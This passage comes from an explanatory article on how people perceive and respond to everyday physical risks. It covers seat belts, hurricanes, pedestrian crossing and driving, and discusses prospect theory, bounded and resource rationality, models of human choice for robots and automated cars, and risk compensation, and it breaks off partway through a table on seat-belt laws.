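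For safety, the formula's main weakness is at very low probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found it a reasonably good approximation between 5% and 95%. It would inflate a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 about 35 times, to 1 in 2,800. But they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them, so we can't use the theory to predict whether a pedestrian at an ordinary kerb will give the risk too much weight or too little. People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

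### One trip at a time

Motorists who didn't wear seat belts seem to have ignored a small risk. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) wanted to explain why few motorists wore belts even though most knew that they worked. The paper estimates that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On a safe trip, wearing a belt takes a little effort and brings no benefit. Almost all trips are safe, so people learn from experience not to bother.

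The risk looks different over a lifetime. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. If each trip carries the same independent risk, the chances of at least one fatal accident and at least one disabling injury are

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 1\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 33\%$$

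The first figure is about right. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, gives the share of people who die in car accidents as about 1 in 140, or 0.7%.

An expected-utility maximiser should make the same decision whether the risk is stated per trip or over a lifetime. Suppose a belt halves the risk of death and the driver values a statistical life at $10 million. Wearing the belt is then worth $1.43 a trip, so the driver should wear it if the nuisance costs less than that. Over 40,000 trips, the benefit comes to about $57,000, but the nuisance is also multiplied by 40,000. If the lifetime figure changes someone's mind, they were not weighing the risk on each trip as the theory requires.

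Slovic and colleagues tested this on 79 people, mostly students. One group read the risks for a single trip, and the other read the risks for 40,000 trips. In the first group, 4 of 41 people (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the second, 39% expected to wear one more often. Compulsory belts or air bags were supported by 78% of the second group and 54% of the first.

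The experiment has a serious flaw, because the groups also read opposite advice. The single-trip figures came with a statement that seat belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime figures with a statement that they were important. The advice may explain some of the difference between the groups. Participants also reported only what they expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues said they had no assurance that the new attitudes would last or affect behaviour.

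Better evidence that people neglect unlikely disasters comes from a farm-management game that Slovic and colleagues had run earlier. Players could insure against any of five hazards for $500 each, and each hazard had an expected loss of $495. Only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, but 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. The prospect theory formula predicts the reverse, since with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values a player should be willing to pay about $1,860 to insure the farm but only $490 to avoid the smaller loss. The players knew the odds, so they seem to have dismissed the rarer hazard as too unlikely to worry about.

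Some people still decide whether to wear a seat belt by judging the risk of each trip. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs* suggests that a short taxi ride on a busy city street may not seem very risky. The researchers it quotes, Şimşekoğlu and Lajunen, recommend making belt use a habit so that people no longer decide each time.

### Optimism about one's own risk

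Prospect theory describes how people weigh a probability they already have in mind, but they can also misjudge the probability itself. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. Misjudging a probability and then misweighting it can compound the error. Someone who believes that a 1% risk is 2%, and then overweights it as the formula predicts, will treat it as about 6%.

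People may also believe that bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. The psychologist Neil Weinstein called this "unrealistic optimism", according to *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic. The optimism tends to be weaker among people who have no control over the event or have already experienced it, according to a review summarised in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*. Drivers should therefore tend to be more optimistic than passengers. Slovic and colleagues cite surveys from several countries in which 75% to 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average.

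Those drivers may be right. If one driver in ten causes all the accidents, the other nine are safer than average. The way psychologists usually measure optimism can also make people look biased when they aren't. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will have a certain accident, that everyone knows whether they are one of the five, and that they rate their risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above). The 95 who are safe might answer −1 and the other five +3. The average is −0.8, so the group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. For the average to be zero, the five would each have to answer +19, which the scale doesn't allow.

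*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for such problems and found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, which is closer to pessimism. This is strong evidence against a finding that most psychologists accept. It also casts doubt on results from *Dynamics of hurricane risk perception*, which found that after two mild seasons, residents of hurricane coasts thought the risk was lower and became more confident that they were less likely than others to suffer a major hurricane. The rating scale can produce more apparent optimism when people think an event is rarer, so the drop in perceived risk could itself explain the added confidence.

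Comparing people's estimates with the actual risk avoids this difficulty. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* cites a study in which smokers who underestimated their own risk of cancer were less likely to quit than smokers who judged it accurately. That fits the view that optimism leads people to take risks, but a smoker who doesn't intend to quit also has a motive to believe that the danger is small.

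### Putting off precautions

Precautions take effort now and may only bring benefits later. People who discount the future steeply will put them off, and may abandon plans that they sincerely made. A common formula for hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a resident has a k of 2 per day, and evacuating means 4 units of trouble on the day of the order but avoids 10 units of expected harm a day later. Five days before the order, the trouble counts as 4/11, or 0.36, and the harm as 10/13, or 0.77, so the resident plans to leave. On the day itself, the trouble counts as 4 and the harm as only 10/3, or 3.3, so the resident stays. Discounting by the same percentage every day would never produce this reversal, because the ratio of the two values would stay the same.

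As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, almost 60% of people in threatened areas said they would evacuate if ordered to, according to *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (Milch, Broad and colleagues, 2018). Once officials issued the orders, fewer than 40% said they would leave, and the share kept falling. Milch and colleagues suggest that the inconvenience of leaving had become more vivid.

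About as many people were at home to take the calls after the orders as before, which counts against the explanation that those willing to leave had already gone. It is harder to rule out that people had learned more about the storm and decided they could sit it out. The interviewers also spoke to different people at each stage, so they didn't observe any individual changing their mind.

Storm shutters provide similar evidence. During Hurricane Irene in 2011, 10% to 18% of the North Carolina residents in most rounds of the survey had put up shutters, rising to only 22% to 32% in the last two rounds. The most common reason for not doing so was that it was "too soon". Waiting can be sensible while a storm may still turn away, but dangerous winds often arrive many hours before its centre, and people who wait too long can't safely climb a ladder.

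### Wind and water

In the hurricane surveys, interviewers also asked people what they feared. They telephoned random samples of coastal residents two or three days before each storm's expected arrival, reaching 633 people before Earl in 2010, 805 before Irene, 355 before Isaac in 2012 and 538 before Sandy. For each storm, the main danger to these residents was flooding, either because they lived close to the water or, with Isaac, because forecasters expected prolonged heavy rain.

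Most residents worried more about wind than flooding. Before Hurricane Earl, 79% thought wind was the greatest threat to their home and 6% thought flooding was. Before Irene, 61% named wind, 11% named flooding and 20% named a combination of the two. Before Isaac, 40% of people living within 500 feet of water still considered wind their main risk. About half of those surveyed before Earl and Irene didn't know how high the sea was likely to rise near them.

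This error is understandable, because the Saffir–Simpson scale categorises hurricanes by wind speed, and most people have experienced strong wind but not a flood. A model that assumes people's beliefs are accurate would predict the wrong precautions, and it would make the same mistake across many households.

Before Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy, residents overestimated their chance of experiencing hurricane-force winds about fivefold. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) link this overestimate to television coverage. Yet only 13% of those in Isaac's path and 17% of those in Sandy's expected any harm to themselves. A modeller therefore can't represent these people's beliefs by scaling every risk up or down by the same factor.

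The share of respondents who intended to evacuate ranged from 16% before Hurricane Earl to 28% before Hurricane Isaac, and never exceeded 38% even among those who knew they lived in an evacuation zone. Only 7% to 10% of calls led to a completed interview, and most respondents were homeowners, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole coast. But respondents' greater concern about wind than water is too large and consistent to dismiss for those reasons.

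*Collecting longitudinal, perishable social science observations during hurricanes* describes surveys that followed the same people through Hurricanes Laura and Marco in 2020, Henri in 2021 and Ian in 2022. The surveys found that residents updated their perceptions as the storms developed, but people who do this can still be wrong about which part of a storm is likely to hurt them.

### Yellow lights and stacked cups

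*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tests whether these findings improve predictions by comparing noisy rationality with a version that replaces expected reward with the value from cumulative prospect theory. Both versions allow for random mistakes in the same way.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They could stop and pay a fine for being late, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red. Most people chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, even though accelerating had the higher expected payoff at 5%. Kwon and colleagues measured the error in each model's predicted shares of choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The prospect theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisy rationality model −3.3, so if the logarithms are natural, the prospect theory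 model's typical error was about 11 times smaller.

The whole advantage came from the 5% case. When the light was very likely to turn red, stopping was the best choice and the models did equally well. In other trials, where one option had a much higher expected reward, participants chose it 93% of the time. So they departed from the best choice mostly when the options were close in value.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while a less stable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The prospect theory model scored −8.7 and noisy rationality −1.3, a very large difference on this scale.

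Neither result is as impressive as it looks. Noisy rationality can never give the option with the higher expected payoff less than a 50% chance. Most people chose the other option, so the closest the model could come was to predict an even split. Prospect theory has several more parameters, enough to fit almost any split between two options. Ordinary caution would also explain the choice of tower. If the utility of points is their square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0. Expected utility theory allows for such preferences, and the noisy model failed partly because Kwon and colleagues gave it raw points to maximise.

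A maze experiment in the same paper is a better test. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to 17 people's moves in one maze, then predicted their moves in another. Prospect theory again did significantly better. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower expected reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10, so at least ten did both. Overweighting small probabilities can explain that combination, which simple risk aversion can't.

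The difference also affected how well people and a robot worked together. Ten people built towers beside a real robot arm and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect theory model, it and the person finished sooner and its arm travelled a shorter distance, because the robot was less likely to reach for the cup the person wanted.

### Are these effects products of the laboratory?

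Friedman's followers could object that students answering questions about imaginary money have little reason to think hard. Tversky and Kahneman had two replies. They put a problem to 156 money managers in which the payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index:

| Choice | Change below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
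| Problem 1, safer option | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Problem 1, riskier option | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem 2, safer option | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem 2, riskier option | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each problem, both options pay the same if the change is below 30 points, so that outcome should not affect the choice. Yet 53% of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Eliminating a risk mattered more to them than reducing a remaining risk by the same amount.

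Their other reply was that people overweight small probabilities even when a lot of money is at stake. Kachelmeier and Shehata ran experiments in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its expected value. This shows that people don't overweight small probabilities merely from lack of effort. However, these were chances of winning, and no experimenter can threaten people with a serious loss, let alone an injury.

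Tversky and Kahneman also rejected the idea that competition eliminates such errors. They pointed out that people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weigh probabilities correctly.

Some of the effects have held up better than others. Several teams have found that people are cautious about unlikely losses but gamble on likely ones. Camerer and Ho used other experiments to estimate the exponent of the probability weighting function for gains at 0.56, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61. Loss aversion appears with and without real payments. In surveys from four storms, people confused wind with water, though the teams that ran the surveys overlapped. Psychologists dispute comparative optimism. They also disagree about whether people overweight or ignore dangers with very small probabilities, which matter most in safety.

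Slovic and colleagues did not think that motorists who left their seat belts off were simply being foolish, because people have limited time, energy and attention and have to ignore some dangers. Anybody who guarded against every remote danger, including falling lifts and exploding televisions, would get nothing else done. Motorists may still have been wrong to ignore the danger of car accidents.

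## The case that people are rational within limits

Other researchers go further than Slovic and colleagues and argue that many apparent misjudgements are sensible ways of deciding for someone with limited time, information, eyesight or memory. If they are right, a modeller can still assume that people choose well, but has to give the model the same limits as the person.

### Satisficing, resource rationality and ecological rationality

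In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, a strategy he called satisficing. A satisficing pedestrian might take the first gap in traffic longer than six seconds, without working out whether a longer gap is likely to follow or whether five seconds would be enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) explains that Simon thought a good way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, so settling for an acceptable option can be rational.

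Resource rationality sets a higher standard. Lieder (2020) defines it as deciding by the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the formula, which in simplified form is

$$RR(h, E, B) = \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of thinking}]$$

where h is a way of deciding, E is the environment and B is the brain that has to carry it out. A resource-rational person uses the h with the highest score among those their brain can manage.

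Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier examples, who gains 1 unit by crossing and loses 100,000 if hit, can step out blind, glance or look carefully. Ignoring the few occasions when they see a car and wait, the scores are:

| Way of deciding | Cost | Dangerous cars missed | Score if 1 crossing in 1,000 has a dangerous car | Score if 1 in 50 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step out blind | 0 | All | −99 | −1,999 |
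| Glance | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Look carefully | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.3 |

On the quiet road a glance is best, even though it makes the pedestrian ten times as likely to be hit as a careful look would. An observer who forgot that looking takes effort would conclude that this pedestrian was careless or put a low value on their own life. On the busier road, the same pedestrian should look carefully.

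Resource rationality therefore concerns the best method of choosing an action, not the best action. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that, like the classical theory, this approach lets modellers derive predictions for situations nobody has studied. Lists of mental shortcuts are less useful for this because, as Lieder and Griffiths point out, psychologists have proposed so many that it is often hard to tell which one people will use in a new situation.

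The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has championed ecological rationality, the view that a shortcut should be judged by how well it works where people use it. Stepping off the kerb when you can't hear an engine is a reasonable rule on a street full of petrol cars, but a bad one if the cars are electric.

The three ideas lead to different questions about a pedestrian who waits for six-second gaps. A follower of Simon would ask only whether six seconds is enough for this person. A resource-rational analysis would have to show that six seconds is better than five or seven, given the effort of judging gaps. Gigerenzer would ask whether the rule works on that kind of road, with that kind of traffic.

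The 2018 review *Unifying Decision-Making* groups optimisation under constraints with unbounded rationality and keeps Simon's satisficing apart from both. This grouping makes sense because finding the best use of limited resources can be harder than the original problem. Defenders of resource rationality can reply that evolution and learning found the strategy, so the person doesn't have to. That is plausible for eyesight and movement, which people practise constantly, but less so for rare accidents, which give people very little to learn from.

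Ecological rationality has a similar weakness. In Columbia Gorge News, Hortal-Sánchez compares the roughly 4,500 people who drown each year in the United States with the two or three who catch a brain infection from an amoeba in warm fresh water. After one such infection made headlines in Iowa, open-water swimmers began to ask whether lakes were safe. Behavioural economists would call this a bias, but Hortal-Sánchez suggests that relying on vivid cases can be an efficient response to uncertainty. It probably was when people heard only about deaths nearby. National news now reports rare deaths from everywhere, so vividness is a poor guide to how common a danger is.

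### Driving without feeling any risk

The psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala applied a similar idea to driving in the 1970s. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen write that drivers try to reach their destinations and satisfy other motives without feeling any risk of an accident. Drivers keep a safety margin, such as a distance from the car in front, and normally feel fear only when the margin becomes too small.

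Drivers tend to prefer speeds below the point at which they think a crash becomes possible. This fits the zero-risk theory better than the idea that they continually weigh risks against benefits. A driver who did that would accept slightly more danger whenever arriving early became slightly more valuable, and would nearly always be knowingly taking some risk.

A safety margin works more like a constraint than a penalty. A driver who stays two seconds behind the next car and feels safe there isn't trading safety for time, so an economist can't use that gap to infer how much the driver values a life. But the economist could use it to learn which situations the driver refuses to enter.

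Summala and Näätänen argue that as driving becomes a habit, the point at which drivers feel afraid shifts, and they end up with safety margins that are too short. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) who needs 1.2 seconds to react covers 36 metres before braking. If the car in front brakes suddenly and both cars brake equally hard, a two-second gap of 60 metres leaves 24 metres to spare, but a one-second gap of 30 metres ends in a collision. Someone who has driven with a one-second gap for years may never have found this out, because no car in front has braked that suddenly.

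TERNZ, a New Zealand transport research company, also reports that some drivers keep too small a safety margin because they misjudge their own skill or the difficulty of the situation. It found that places where drivers greatly underestimate the risk are more hazardous than places where they judge it correctly. So the zero-risk theory partly agrees with the view that people misjudge danger in predictable ways. It adds the explanation that drivers adjust sensibly to their experience, but ordinary experience contains too few emergencies. Vaa has since built a model of driving that keeps Näätänen and Summala's idea of a "subjective risk monitor" and connects it with research on emotion.

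### Acts that made sense at the time

Accident investigators call their version of the middle view local rationality. *Local Rationality*, an article on aviation safety, advises investigators to accept that a decision made sense to the person who made it, and then find out why. People act on the information they have at the time, and what seems urgent to one person may not seem urgent to another. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, included local rationality in its ten principles of systems thinking for safety in 2014.

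Suppose an air traffic controller misses a pilot's mistake in repeating an instruction, and the aircraft climbs to the wrong height. An investigator replaying the recording hears the mistake at once. But the controller was handling six aircraft, heard the reply begin correctly, and turned to two others that were getting too close. Punishing the controller would leave the next one with the same workload. A limit on traffic, or an automatic warning when an aircraft climbs too far, would be more likely to prevent an accident.

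The principle is useful, but it isn't evidence that people are rational. An investigator who assumes from the start that the act made sense can't later present this as a finding. The standard is also low, since the controller's decision may have made sense given what they believed even though a more careful controller would have listened to the whole reply.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how decisions like these can lead a whole organisation into danger. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the business fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers try to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

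Suppose a maintenance crew has to check a valve twice on every shift. Skipping the second check saves ten minutes but raises the chance of a serious leak from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per shift. A crew that skips it on 200 shifts a year saves 33 hours annually and can expect one serious leak in 50 years. After five years, there is a 90% chance that no serious leak has happened, and the crew may reasonably think the second check was pointless. They might then start skipping something else. Rasmussen thought several layers of protection could make this worse, because skipping one has no visible effect as long as the others work.

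Accounts of drift usually start with an accident and work backwards. Investigators rarely study organisations that took the same shortcuts without having an accident, so it's hard to know how often drift leads to disaster. Rasmussen's model explains well how sensible people can end up working dangerously, but it doesn't predict when a particular crew will have an accident.

### Crossing with imperfect eyesight

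Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the middle view more precisely. They compared their simulated pedestrian, which had learned to cross with imperfect eyesight, with the 20 people who pressed buttons in the virtual-reality experiment by Giles and colleagues (2019).

The simulated pedestrian judges how far away a car is from its angle below the horizon, with small random errors in the angle. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the road, an error of a tenth of a degree changes the apparent distance of a car 32 metres away by about 1.1 metres, and that of a car 64 metres away by about 4.2 metres. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, turns successive observations into the best available estimate of the car's position and speed. The pedestrian earns 20 points for a safe crossing and loses 20 for a collision, with a small deduction for time. In some versions,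 the pedestrian also loses points for crossing while the car appears to be growing quickly, which Wang and colleagues call looming aversion.

They compared four versions on four habits that other researchers had observed:

| Version | Accepts longer gaps more often | Prefers faster cars at the same time gap | Crosses sooner if a nearby yielding car is slow | Crosses sooner if the car stops further away | Average error in crossing time |
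|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect eyesight, no looming aversion | No | No | No | No | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 0.94 s |
| Imperfect eyesight only | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 1.30 s |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.34 s |

The preference for faster cars is the most impressive result. Nothing in the points system favours fast cars, and the version of the model with looming aversion alone didn't show the preference. It appeared only when Wang and colleagues added imperfect eyesight. The preference could therefore be the best that a person with ordinary eyes can do.

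Wang and colleagues can't fully explain why this happens. Their best guess is that estimates of arrival time are more scattered for slower cars, which makes caution worthwhile. But to explain why pedestrians step out sooner in front of slow yielding cars, they point out that a slow car is closer for the same arrival time and so easier to locate. Both explanations could be true, because one is about judging when the car will arrive and the other about judging where it is, but it isn't obvious which effect should be stronger in a new situation.

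The evidence for the speed preference in people was also weaker in this experiment than in some others. At the two longer gaps, the effect on whether people accepted the gap fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057 and 0.077). The effect on how soon they pressed the button was clear when the car was 4.58 seconds away.

A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues didn't measure anyone's eyesight. They chose the size of the visual errors that best fitted each participant's button presses. Looming aversion is an added preference, not a limit, and the model fitted much less well without it. The points are also arbitrary. Wang and colleagues set them by hand so that the version of the model with perfect eyesight would behave reasonably, and being hit is only as bad as crossing safely is good. No participant could get hurt, so the experiment can't settle what risks people would accept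 at a real kerb.

However, the model isn't flexible enough to fit any behaviour. Using the same two numbers for all 20 people, one for visual error and one for looming aversion, raised the average error in crossing time only from 0.34 to 0.36 seconds. This simpler version also scored better on a standard statistical measure that penalises extra parameters. Developers of automated cars could use such a model too. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, the simulated pedestrians they currently use generally don't reproduce these habits systematically.

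### Looking a few steps ahead

People may also not think very far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied this limit in two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a series of roads within 30 seconds and lost more points if a red car hit them than if a yellow or green one did. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway.

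Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what rewards someone is pursuing from what they do. The standard method assumes noisy rationality with unlimited foresight, so the person adds up the rewards of all future steps before choosing. Kim and colleagues changed this in two stages:

1. They learned one set of rewards for each participant, together with four simulated players who all pursue those rewards. In the crossing game, the players count the rewards of the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. On the highway they count 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each player uses a rough learned estimate for everything beyond that point.
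2. They then trained a separate program to decide how much weight each player should get in each situation.

If s is the situation, a is an action and h is the number of steps, the predicted probability of the action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Here π^h is the behaviour of the player who counts h steps, and p(h | s) is that player's weight in state s. For example, a two-step player might move forward with probability 0.8 and a ten-step player with probability 0.4. If their weights are 75% and 25%, the model predicts a move forward with probability 0.7. Near a car the weights might reverse, and the prediction would fall to 0.5.

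Kim and colleagues tested the predictions on road layouts and traffic held out of training. The table gives the share of actions where each model's most likely choice matched the participant's.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight (the standard method) | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed, limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| A mixture that stays fixed during each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
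| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without inferring rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary improved accuracy over the standard method by 9.8 percentage points in the crossing game and 8.9 on the highway. Most of the gain in the crossing game came from limiting foresight, whereas letting it vary mattered more on the highway. Part of the highway gain came from a separate change: Kim and colleagues removed a technical term from the standard method, which alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

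Despite these improvements, direct imitation still predicted actions better in both games. Participants on the highway did nothing in 79.4% of the situations in the test, so always predicting "do nothing" would have been more accurate than the foresight model. But when Kim and colleagues let the models drive, the foresight model's crash rate differed from each participant's by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for imitation. The standard method did about as well as the foresight model, at 16.

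It is also unclear whether the model measured foresight. The estimated foresight became shorter near cars in the crossing game and longer near the car ahead on the highway. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a similar shift could appear if people always looked equally far ahead but made more or fewer random errors near vehicles. On the highway, the size of each person's shift also varied a lot when the researchers retrained the model, so it isn't a reliable measure of an individual driver.

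The participants took risks that few people would take on a real road. They crashed in 72% of the highway episodes, and cars hit them in about 42% of the crossings. When this happened, they lost points and perhaps part of a bonus worth up to $3.60 in the crossing game. The study therefore supports limited foresight as a description of fast decisions in a game, but it gives only indirect evidence about how people act when their lives are at stake.

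When the goal is to infer people's values from their behaviour, the rewards a model infers matter more than its accuracy. The rewards inferred with varying foresight correlated with those from the standard method at 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the highway game. When the new model was trained again from a different starting point, its rewards correlated with those from its first run at 0.80 and 0.87. So in these games, modelling people's limits more realistically changed the estimate of what they wanted only slightly more than chance differences in training did.

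### Whether limits can explain anything at all

Critics object that a modeller who adds enough limits can make any behaviour look optimal. On the quiet road in the first table, a pedestrian who steps out blind scores −99. Assuming that looking takes more effort doesn't make this the best choice, because staying on the kerb scores 0. But the modeller can add a second limit, poor memory, and suppose that the pedestrian has forgotten every close call and believes that fewer than one crossing in a million has a dangerous car. Under that belief, stepping out blind scores slightly better than glancing, so it counts as optimal for someone with such a poor memory.

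*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis, the usual way of building these models, as adding a penalty for thinking to the person's utility function. If nobody has measured that penalty, researchers can adjust it to fit whatever the rest of the model fails to explain. The best behaviour also depends on how researchers represent the penalty. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), it may be a shortcut or a muted response to new evidence.

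*Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes the steps of resource-rational analysis. Researchers start from the ideal solution, restrict it to what a limited mind could do, find the best method within those limits, test its predictions, and revise the model. Revising a model after a failed test is normal in science, but if researchers change the limits until the behaviour comes out as optimal, they have only assumed that people are rational.

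Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this criticism. They say psychologists often use "bounded rationality" so loosely that infinitely many mental processes would fit it. They propose taking the limits from research that measures the mind's basic operations, and only then working out the best strategy within those limits. The modeller of the blind pedestrian would have to test the pedestrian's memory before using its limits to explain the pedestrian's behaviour.

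Experimenters can also impose a limit themselves. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave people puzzles to solve under different time limits. As the time limits got shorter, people gradually fell back on choices they had learned earlier, and a model of bounded rationality fit the results well. This is better evidence than inferring a limit from the choices it is supposed to explain, because the experimenters knew how much time each person had. However, they still had to estimate from the choices how much thinking people could do in that time, and mistakes on the puzzles couldn't harm anyone.

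Wang and colleagues' model passes part of this test. Versions with only one of its two assumptions failed to reproduce some of the habits, so the model could have been wrong. A stricter test would measure how accurately each person judges a car's distance and speed, put those figures into the model, and use it to predict when that person will cross, with no adjustment of the visual error to fit the crossing data. Looming aversion would have to be measured separately because it is a preference, not a limit. Kim and colleagues suggest a comparable test for foresight, in which the same people are put under time pressure to see whether the number of steps they seem to look ahead changes.

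## Whether people adjust when danger rises or falls

If people weigh danger against benefit, they should take more risks when something protects them and fewer when they lose that protection. Researchers call this risk compensation. It helps test the three accounts, because someone who judges danger by feel will respond to different things than someone who weighs the actual risk.

### How much faster a protected driver should go

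Suppose a driver is choosing a speed s for a trip. Driving faster saves time, but the chance of a crash rises with the square of the speed. The cost of the trip is

$$C(s) = \frac{T}{s} + V d c s^2$$

where T/s is the cost of the time, cs² is the probability of a crash, d is the probability that a crash kills the driver, and V is the value the driver puts on their own life. The cost is lowest at the speed where going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it adds in danger:

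$$\frac{T}{s^2} = 2Vdcs, \quad \text{so} \quad s^* = \left(\frac{T}{2Vdc}\right)^{1/3}$$

If a seat belt halves d, the driver's best speed rises by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 26%. Crashes become 59% more likely, so the driver's risk of death falls by 21%, instead of the 50% it would fall at the original speed. The driver is still better off, but pedestrians face the extra crashes and the belt doesn't protect them.

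This is a partial offset, because some of the safety gain remains; a full offset would leave none. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. A maximiser might fully offset a safety gain by coincidence, but Wilde's theory predicts a full offset whenever the target stays the same.

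| Response to the belt | Speed | Crashes | Driver's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Unchanged | Unchanged | −50% |
| Partial offset (the driver above) | +26% | +59% | −21% |
| Full offset | +41% | +100% | Unchanged |

The size of the offset depends on what speed is worth to the driver. If each extra kilometre per hour were equally valuable at any speed, the best speed would double, and so would the driver's risk of death. Rational choice theory therefore predicts that a protected driver will speed up, but not how much of the safety gain will remain.

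### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

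Peltzman's model resembles the one above. The driver chooses how long to spend on a trip and how much to spend on precautions, and a safer car makes it worth driving faster. The model doesn't determine whether the extra accidents will outweigh the protection, so the claim of a full offset rests on his data. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, explains that Peltzman used trends in published death figures alongside economic and other variables. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

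This method requires estimating how many people would have died without the rules. Critics found errors in the data, and the model failed to predict death rates from before the rules. Peltzman's monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes a weaker claim in one place, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that safety standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists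 and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. However, careful drivers may have been more likely to own the safer cars, which would make the standards look more effective than they were.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. "Primary" laws, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by 11.

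A belt can't protect a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths among these people should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav estimated the change in deaths per mile driven for each 10% rise in belt use:

| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
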